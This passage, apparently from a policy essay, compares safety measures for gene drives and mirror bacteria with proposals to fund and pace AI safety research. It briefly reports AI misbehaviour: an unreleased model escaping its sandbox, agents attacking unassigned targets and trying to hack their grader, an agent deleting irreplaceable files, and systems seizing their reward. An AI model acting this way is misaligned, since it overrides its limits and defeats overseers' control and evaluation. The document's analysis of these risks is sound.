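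Esvelt led the MIT team that worked on what he calls a daisy drive, a chain of genetic elements in which each one helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first element, so it gradually disappears, then the second does, and eventually the spread stops. When the project began, MIT Media Lab described the idea as "mostly theoretical". Esvelt had called for safeguards and then received money to develop one. This is a conflict of interest, though few other people had the expertise.

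After two years, DARPA had more results on gene editing in general than on gene drives. DARPA's *Safe Genes Tool Kit Takes Shape* (2019) reports a sensitive test for unintended edits in mice, and software that analyses an editing experiment in under a minute. The Massachusetts General team found that base editors, which some scientists had expected to be safer because they do not fully cut the DNA, were also altering RNA throughout the cell. The team then redesigned the editors to do this much less. These results make gene therapy safer and, as a spillover, more likely to work.

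The Riverside team developed a new way of using sterile insects to reduce mosquito numbers. The effect is local and self-limiting, so nobody would need to reverse it. For a health department that wants fewer mosquitoes in one city, this may address the danger of gene drives better than any method of recalling them.

### Halting a drive in a cage

Esvelt and others had reversed a drive in yeast by 2015. In 2016 Wegrzyn knew of no other effort of that kind, according to Xconomy's *With New Program, DARPA To Encourage Safety “Brakes” For Gene Editing*. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* (Chennuri, Adelman and Myles, 2022) reviewed more than a dozen ways to limit a drive and concluded that the controls had advanced more slowly than the drives. An ideal drive would work fully until someone triggered its removal and then leave the population exactly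 as it was before, but no such system existed.

The reversal drive in yeast replaced more than 99 percent of the original drive but left the yeast with a different drive. In fruit flies, researchers built elements that use the drive's Cas9 to destroy or replace it. *Gene drives*, a 2024 review, reports that one type disabled the drive with over 99 percent efficiency within ten generations, although the broken drive stayed in the flies' DNA. Another type deleted the drive but sometimes damaged the chromosome. A chemical off switch removed the drive inefficiently, and its trigger was a drug used to induce abortions, making it unsuitable for spraying over a wetland.

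The best results came from anti-CRISPR proteins, which some viruses make to protect themselves from the Cas9 of the bacteria they infect. Two of the Safe Genes teams had studied how such proteins block gene editing. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of one in *Anopheles gambiae*, an important carrier of malaria. The "anti-drive" mosquitoes produced the protein in the cells that make eggs and sperm. Males with a suppression drive passed it to 96 percent of their offspring, and females to 99 percent. In mosquitoes that also had the anti-drive, the figures fell to 52 and 55 percent, which is roughly ordinary inheritance.

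The researchers then released both kinds of mosquito into cages. In a medium-sized cage with only the drive, the population died out after 274 days. In a similar cage with the anti-drive, the drive had vanished by day 180 and the population survived. They repeated the experiment in large cages, where mosquitoes can behave more naturally. The population with only the drive was sterile from day 88. The population with the anti-drive survived, but 5 to 20 percent of its mosquitoes still had the drive in the last 60 days.

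These trials show that people can stop a drive, at least indoors. They did not restore the wild population, because by the end about nine in ten mosquitoes in the large cage had the anti-drive. Mosquitoes also inherit the anti-drive in the ordinary way, so researchers have to release many carriers, which would be much harder across a country than in a cage. *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread*, a paper on an earlier version of the same mosquito, points out that an anti-drive that does little harm to its carriers could persist and block later drives as well. A country that used one to stop a harmful drive might then be unable to use a beneficial drive later.

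Researchers have partly met the 2014 recommendations. They can show that a countermeasure works against a specific drive, but it halts the drive rather than reversing it. They have shown this before any release, which is a better order of events than the American reactor programme followed.

### Gene drives in 2026

By early 2024, researchers had tested self-sustaining drives only in laboratories. The work has since moved closer to places with malaria. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) reports that Tanzanian scientists have built a gene drive mosquito. Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute told a June 2026 conference in Arusha that the aim was to modify mosquitoes so they can no longer carry or transmit the malaria parasite (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). Leaving the mosquitoes alive avoids some of the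 ecological risk of a suppression drive, though the genetic change would still spread across borders.

Esvelt and colleagues considered it nearly certain that gene drives would spread across political borders, and laboratory safeguards do not settle who may consent to that. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Cage trials can supply only part of that evidence. But people die of malaria while countries wait. In 2014, Esvelt and colleagues put the toll at more than 650,000 a year, most of them children.

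### Life in mirror image

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like left and right hands, cannot be turned to match. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

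A mirror bacterium on its own would live just as its ordinary counterpart does, but it would interact differently with other organisms. Enzymes and immune proteins recognise molecules largely by shape, so those that fit a molecule generally do not fit its mirror image. The body is therefore slow to break down mirror-image molecules, which is useful in a drug but could be very dangerous in a bacterium that can multiply.

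### The warning of December 2024

The warning appeared in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), alongside a separate 299-page technical report. The 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, as well as David Relman of the Cambridge Working Group. Some had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk. Like the biologists of 1974, they were arguing against their own field's ambitions, which makes the warning more credible.

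Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would respond poorly to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked in people, other animals and plants. Outdoors, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. One of them, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, told The New York Times (2024) that the consequences "could be globally disastrous".

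They made the following recommendations, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe:

- Nobody should be permitted to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they will not pay for it.
- Governments and others should prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring who buys the components of mirror DNA.
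- Other research on mirror molecules, and most research on synthetic cells, should face no new restrictions.

Adamala and colleagues made a much weaker request for safety research. They wrote that programmes to prepare for mirror bacteria "might be considered" in case prevention failed, but suggested no budget. These programmes could study how individual mirror molecules affect the immune system and develop ways to detect mirror organisms without building one. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems.

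They also rejected containment as a solution. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much like the disabled bacteria of the 1970s. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and someone who wanted a dangerous version could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

### How strong is the case?

The warning about mirror life depends on inference, as the scientists who issued it acknowledge. Experiments have shown that immune systems respond weakly to individual mirror proteins, but nobody has tested a whole mirror bacterium, because none exists. Anyone who thinks the risk is overstated can fairly point to the early fears about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which turned out to be largely unfounded.

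Another reason for doubt is that many nutrients have a handedness too, so a mirror bacterium would be unable to use much of what ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues reply that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and that many natural environments and the insides of animals contain enough of these. This makes survival outside a laboratory plausible, but it does not show that mirror bacteria would outcompete ordinary ones. They claim only that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet.

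The comparison with the 1970s also has limits. The specialists who met at Falmouth in 1977 could examine a real strain and list the traits it had lost. Researchers have no equivalent way to get reassurance about mirror bacteria, and a mistake could be irreversible. Because the benefits are limited, a ban seems reasonable even if the chance of disaster is small.

Few scientists seem to want mirror bacteria. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making them is a very bad idea. Ireland then explains that prevention is proving harder than it sounds. One difficulty is where to draw the line. Making one mirror protein for a medicine is harmless, but the signatories want to prevent anyone from making the hundreds that a cell needs. A chemist whose work falls between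 the two could face purchase checks or nervous funders despite having no interest in mirror life. The signatories tried to protect this chemistry, but any rule strict enough to stop someone determined to build mirror bacteria at an early stage will also restrict some of it.

Adamala and colleagues promised further discussions in 2025, and scientists in other countries took up the subject, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reported that in June 2026 some of those who fear the worst were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) reported in November 2026 that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, one of the research topics Adamala and colleagues had suggested. Detection would be most useful for catching a forbidden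 experiment or a very small outbreak, since they doubt that anyone could stop a large one.

### Safeguards or a ban

Esvelt and Church supported safeguards for gene drives in 2014 and a ban on mirror bacteria in 2024. The facts of the two cases largely explain the difference. Gene drives might prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, while Adamala and colleagues found few benefits of mirror bacteria that chemists could not achieve in other ways.

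Gene drives and mirror bacteria also differ in their possible countermeasures. A reversal drive would spread about as fast as the drive it was meant to undo, so research on it had a realistic chance of producing something useful. No comparable countermeasure is foreseeable for mirror bacteria.

A ban on mirror life is also easier to enforce than a ban on gene drives. In 2014 many laboratories had the skills to attempt a gene drive, and one succeeded within a year. Mirror bacteria would require large investments and major advances, so a few funders could block most of the work by refusing to fund it. Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, estimated that mirror bacteria could become feasible in 10 to 30 years. The work will presumably get cheaper as that time approaches, making a refusal to fund it less effective.

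Neither group asked for a share of a research budget, and a share would have done them little good. Hardly anyone was spending money on gene drives in 2014, so a tenth or even a third of that spending would have paid for very little. If the ban on mirror life works, spending on the capability will stay at zero, and any money for detection or immune studies will have to come from another budget.

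## The call for one third of AI research budgets

In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues asked companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, so a third of such a budget would have been a great deal of money. By contrast, a share of research spending on gene drives in 2014 would have bought little safety.

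### Early appeals

The idea that safety knowledge should keep pace with machines is decades old. In a lecture in December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the common belief that a machine can only do what its designers put into it and so always stays under their control. He described a checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Machines also work much faster than people, so people might understand what a machine is doing too late to stop it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that people's understanding of their machines "should in general develop pari passu", or at an equal pace, with the machines' performance, but he did not ask for funding or propose a rule.

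By 1994 computer scientists were building software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) issued a "call to arms", arguing that before anyone released such agents into the real world, the field needed a credible and practical way to stop them from doing harm. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to get a disk below 90 percent full, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that had no backup.

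Weld and Etzioni made a first attempt at meeting this milestone condition. Their agent follows two kinds of standing rule. A "dont-disturb" rule, such as never deleting a file without a copy on tape, overrides the user's orders, but those orders override a "restore" rule, such as recompressing any file the agent has opened. If a dont-disturb condition is true at the start, it must remain true in every later state, while a restore condition only has to be true again at the end. The agent checks each action before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would break a rule, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If it finds no safe plan, it refuses the task.

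The method assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about its starting state, that nothing else changed while it worked, and that its actions had fully predictable effects. These assumptions rarely hold outside a laboratory. Weld and Etzioni also could not enforce their condition.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many AI researchers. An attached document listed research topics ranging from proving that software meets its specification to keeping AI systems under human control. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The letter did not specify how much of this research was needed or compare it with spending on AI capabilities.

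### What the 2023 paper asked for

Geoffrey Hinton made that comparison in May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2023), he called a pause in development "utterly unrealistic" because China would not stop. He wanted people instead to keep developing AI but to "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The Logic reported that both had argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

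In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, asked big technology companies and government funders to reserve "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" for work on safety and ethics. It described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a company reserved one third and spent the rest on capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much as safety and ethics. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to research that was neither. The paper does not explain which split it means, and the difference would matter a great deal to an auditor.

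The version that *Science* published in May 2024 kept the figure and the comparison. It gave these reasons for spending more:

- Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.
- Developers could improve capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but many safety problems needed dedicated research.
- Relatively few people had worked on these problems, so more effort might produce results.
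- Without breakthroughs, developers would have to risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accepted more risk.
- Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend more than companies were spending, but they don't show why the share should be one third rather than a tenth or a half, and the paper contains no calculation for the number. By contrast, the Berkner panel had itemised its request in 1959, and Maynard could at least cite an assessment to support his $50 million for nanotechnology. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

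They were more specific about the research itself. The October text listed five areas, and the *Science* version expanded them to nine in two groups. One group was meant to make AI reliably safe:

- **Oversight and honesty:** stopping capable systems from exploiting weak tests, for instance with answers that are false but convincing
- **Robustness:** making systems behave predictably in new situations
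- **Interpretability:** understanding how a model works internally, instead of only observing its behaviour
- **Inclusive development:** reducing bias and taking account of the values of the people AI affects
- **Emerging challenges:** preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of its own reward signal

The other group was meant to help governments regulate AI and to limit the damage if safety measures failed. It covered tests for dangerous capabilities and for a model's inclination to use them, assessment of risks to society, and defences against attacks that use AI. Bengio and colleagues warned that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model may behave slightly differently outside the test, or gain the ability through later improvements. Any rule that depends on such tests therefore needs a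 large safety margin.

The list is broad enough that a company could easily relabel existing work. It could count its ordinary work on reducing errors as robustness, and its network security as defence against attacks.

### Rules to go with the money

The spending request was one sentence in a paper mostly about government. Besides licences, audits and a power to halt development, the signatories asked in their policy supplement for whistleblower protections and a register of AI systems, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023). By May 2024 they also wanted external auditors to have full access to advanced models from the start of development, including the ability to retrain them.

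Bengio and colleagues thought developers should have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will keep risks within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical device companies already do this. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows its system best, while the government sets the limits and checks the argument. The paper also recommended rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still agree on such milestone conditions.

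Under a fixed share, a company would have to spend a third of its research budget on safety whether its models were improving quickly or had stopped improving.

The paper had 24 authors in October and 25 in May. Stuart Russell, one of them, described it to TIME as "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". None of the leading AI companies took part, but the disclosures in *Science* show that several authors had founded AI companies or advised frontier labs, and one joined Google DeepMind after the paper was written. The academics also had a conflict of interest, because their field would receive much of the public money, although many had built their careers on making AI more capable.

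The same month, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a matching statement. IDAIS (2023) called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. It also recommended compulsory registration of models above a certain capability. The statement shows that the idea also had support in China, but it does not independently confirm the one-third figure, because Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang contributed to both texts.

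### The critics

Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the research was premature. In June 2023 he told the BBC that it was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He argued that engineers learn to make a machine safe by building it and fixing what goes wrong, and that nobody yet knew what human-level AI would look like.

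Bengio and colleagues answered that some failures might be irreversible, and that people had taken decades to confront climate change but might not have decades for AI. The turbojet comparison was a reasonable warning against designing safeguards for an imaginary machine, and reactor researchers did spend years on the wrong accident, but much of the list concerned models that already existed. LeCun's argument also grew weaker as AI improved. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

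Days after the October paper came out, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. He thought Bengio and Hinton were helping their case. Other developers made a similar complaint about licences, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Bengio told TIME that the complaint was "completely false", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants opened each year.

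Bengio's answer is better, though it depends on where regulators set the threshold and whether they raise it as computing gets cheaper. Russell's comparison is weak evidence of how much an AI licence would cost. Neither reply was needed for the spending request, since organisations with small budgets would have to spend only small amounts.

Researchers who study the harms AI already causes had a different objection. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised the letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of hypothetical future minds distracts from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic media. They wanted regulation to focus on those companies.

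Bengio and colleagues replied in their paper that there was no need to choose between addressing present and future risks, because the two often have similar causes and solutions. A model trained toward a badly chosen target can spread misinformation today and might do something worse if it were more capable. Their proposed third also covered ethical use from the start, and they added inclusive development in May 2024. This answers the charge that they ignored present harms, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money, since a company could comply by spending its entire third on either kind of problem.

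### What companies promised

Some of the paper's requests soon became common practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The paper had called for similar "if-then" commitments, but Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, a month before the paper appeared. TIME had noted that the paper's recommendations were not new and closely matched the most popular ideas in a May 2023 survey of experts. The paper probably strengthened support for the idea rather than originating it.

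The one-third request had less success. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release for the *Science* version, legal scholar and co-author Gillian Hadfield said that the labs were "spending far less on safety" than on making AI more capable, and that a third should be the minimum.

One frontier lab, OpenAI, had already promised a specific share of its compute to safety research. Its *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team had four years to learn how to control AI much smarter than humans. Developers were relying on people to judge a model's answers, which would fail once people could no longer follow those answers. The team planned to build an AI system about as good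 at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of compute to expand its work. Such a system could presumably do capability research too, so the project might also have advanced AI capabilities a great deal.

### Twenty percent of what?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem "over the next four years". The pledge excluded any compute that OpenAI bought later, and it did not specify how much the researchers would get in any one year.

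*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table shows how much compute the team would get under these readings if OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and the amount doubled each year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years.

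| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all 1,500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 level every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 level every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |
| For comparison, a constant 20% of current compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

Even the most generous of the three readings comes to about a twentieth of the total. If safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, as Gan assumes, a fixed amount would also produce less progress each year as total compute grows.

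Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got far less from the regular compute budget, which the company revised every quarter. When its researchers asked for extra capacity between budgets, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, routinely told them no. The sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in these decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

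All the sources were anonymous. Some feared for their jobs, and others could have lost shares in the company under exit agreements that forbade criticism. Leike publicly supported their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources thought the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted Hinton as saying that Sutskever had wanted significant resources for safety and Altman had not wanted to spend too much. But Hinton did not work at OpenAI and had been Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, so his account adds little evidence.

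There is strong evidence that the team was short of compute, but the pledge was so vague that OpenAI could have denied breaking it, a defence it did not offer Kahn. The announcement called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute, so the 20 percent was for the problem and not only for that team. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the company could even have been on schedule, since the four years run until July 2027.

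In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, and far better than its supervisor, when the training method reinforced its own high-confidence answers. The result was encouraging, but the method worked less well on other tasks, and the experiments did not test a deceptive model. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

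### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which then had about 25 people. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report that Leike urged the remaining staff to make the cultural change he thought the company needed. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving to "match the stakes of each new model". They planned to rely more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones, and wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities".

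The company said that the researchers would join its wider research arm. Holmes took the argument for this seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but also found good reasons for scepticism. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn about problems earlier and find it easier to get changes made. Denison had made a similar point about nanotechnology in 2007, but he also wanted risk research to have its own budget. Without one, nobody can tell how much of a combined team's compute goes to safety or check whether the company is keeping its 20 percent pledge.

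More people left over the summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the cofounder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, estimated that the number of people at the company working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

### Public money

Government funding for AI safety started very low. In its release, the University of Oxford compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. That comparison is not very fair, since the drug agency inspects factories and approves products, and the institute had no such powers. A more telling comparison is with the cost of GPT-4, the kind of model the institute had to study, which Altman had put at more than $100 million, or more than ten times the institute's annual budget.

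Britain spent more, committing an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Much of this was for testing models, so that Britain would not depend entirely on what companies reported about them. The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million, partly from companies and other governments, and had £27 million by early 2026.

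In its 2024 budget, Canada's government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, most of it for computing infrastructure. About 2 percent of the total, C$50 million, was for a safety institute, compared with the third that Bengio, who works in Montreal, had asked public funders to provide. The package was not purely a research budget, however, and some of the computing power will presumably support safety research.

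Funding for safety research has grown since the 37 grants of 2015. The international statements probably helped, but ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject by early 2023, and Britain announced its £100 million that April, six months before the one-third paper.

### Counting papers, people and dollars

The estimate that safety accounts for 1 to 3 percent of AI publications came from two sources at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of them, the center's Emerging Technology Observatory, found about 30,000 safety papers between 2017 and 2022, or 2 percent of all AI papers. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled over the period.

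80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, used a much narrower definition of safety work. It estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that about $50 million had gone to such work in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. Those 400 people would each have had to publish more than 12 papers a year to produce all the safety papers, so most of the papers must come from people outside that count, such as engineers who study why an image recognition system fails in fog.

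Staff numbers at OpenAI give another estimate. The company had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 was roughly 3 percent of its staff. That figure excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, whom OpenAI described as separate. Including them would raise the share, perhaps considerably, but the company did not publish their number.

Estimates based on compute could also differ. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure similar to the 2023 pledge, but monitoring a model is an ongoing use of compute that need not produce any research.

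The choice of unit can matter as much as the definition. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom work on safety. They use 1 percent of its compute, because training a large model takes far more than studying one. The lab keeps most of its capability research secret but publishes its safety work, so 40 of its 100 papers are about safety. The safety share is 5 percent by staff, 1 percent by compute and 40 percent by publications. The lab could truthfully advertise that more than a third of its published research was about safety, but Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of its budget.

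## Proposals to pace AI by moving computing power into safety research

The 2023 calls to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety measured effort mainly in money. By 2026, AI systems were doing a large part of the research at frontier labs, and compute had become a better measure. A lab can add researchers by running more copies of its own model, and it can switch those copies from safety to capability work almost immediately. Counting staff or salaries would leave out most of these changes.

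Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures on the change. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the real gain in productivity was unclear. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes a second measure, which grades research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26 percent of the work by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from broad instructions while people supervised. To calculate the percentage, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how much AI contributed to each kind, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the grades. Because Claude was judging its own role,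 the exact percentage is doubtful, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

Compute is also easier to check than effort. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Data centres are hard to hide, and they leave chip purchase records and electricity bills. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

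When AI automates research, giving safety a fixed share of computing power lets safety and capability research speed up together, but legislators and outside testers don't speed up with them. Many proposals in 2026 therefore called for "pacing", which the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes as deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities to allow time for other precautions.

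### What the labs' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went online on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies. The count had reached 1,324 by 31 July, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao). Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI after his team ran short of compute, signed as an Anthropic employee. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

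The signatories warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

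The statement does not define how fast is too fast or what should trigger a slowdown. It specifies no share of compute for safety research and no sum for developing the tools, and it includes no requests to the signatories' employers in the meantime. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

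This vagueness probably helped the statement attract both executives and their critics, but it left the hard work of defining pacing undone. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents could accuse its supporters of wanting almost anything.

### Amodei's plan and the problem of acting alone

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published a fuller argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that labs had to slow their progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He had thought the 2023 request for a six-month pause was premature because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

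Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises the two developments that changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems get better at building the next generation of AI systems. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

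Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Labs would admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development.
3. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other labs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that outside evaluators would have permanent access. Amodei justified this by admitting that, however long Anthropic's safety reports became, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

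In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Amodei wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first during a pause, and that the world would lose great benefits or get them later.

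Amodei's case for slowing down together depends on the claim that slowing down alone achieves little. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Anthropic had warned earlier in 2026 that a slowdown by one company could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going. Amodei adds that a leading lab can pull others towards better practices by attracting staff and customers who care about them, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

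METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, then studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees, reviewed internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

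The estimate is rough. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

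The finding weakens the case for relying on a careful leader, because a lab that doubles its pace adds to the competitive pressure that, by its own account, stops everyone else from slowing down. It does not show that Amodei broke a promise, since he had called for a joint slowdown and most of the acceleration came before his essay. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

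OpenAI provides some evidence that a lab can pause work on its top models without waiting for others, at least briefly. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of those models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Their essay named no outside body that could verify such a pause.

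### Six percent of research compute

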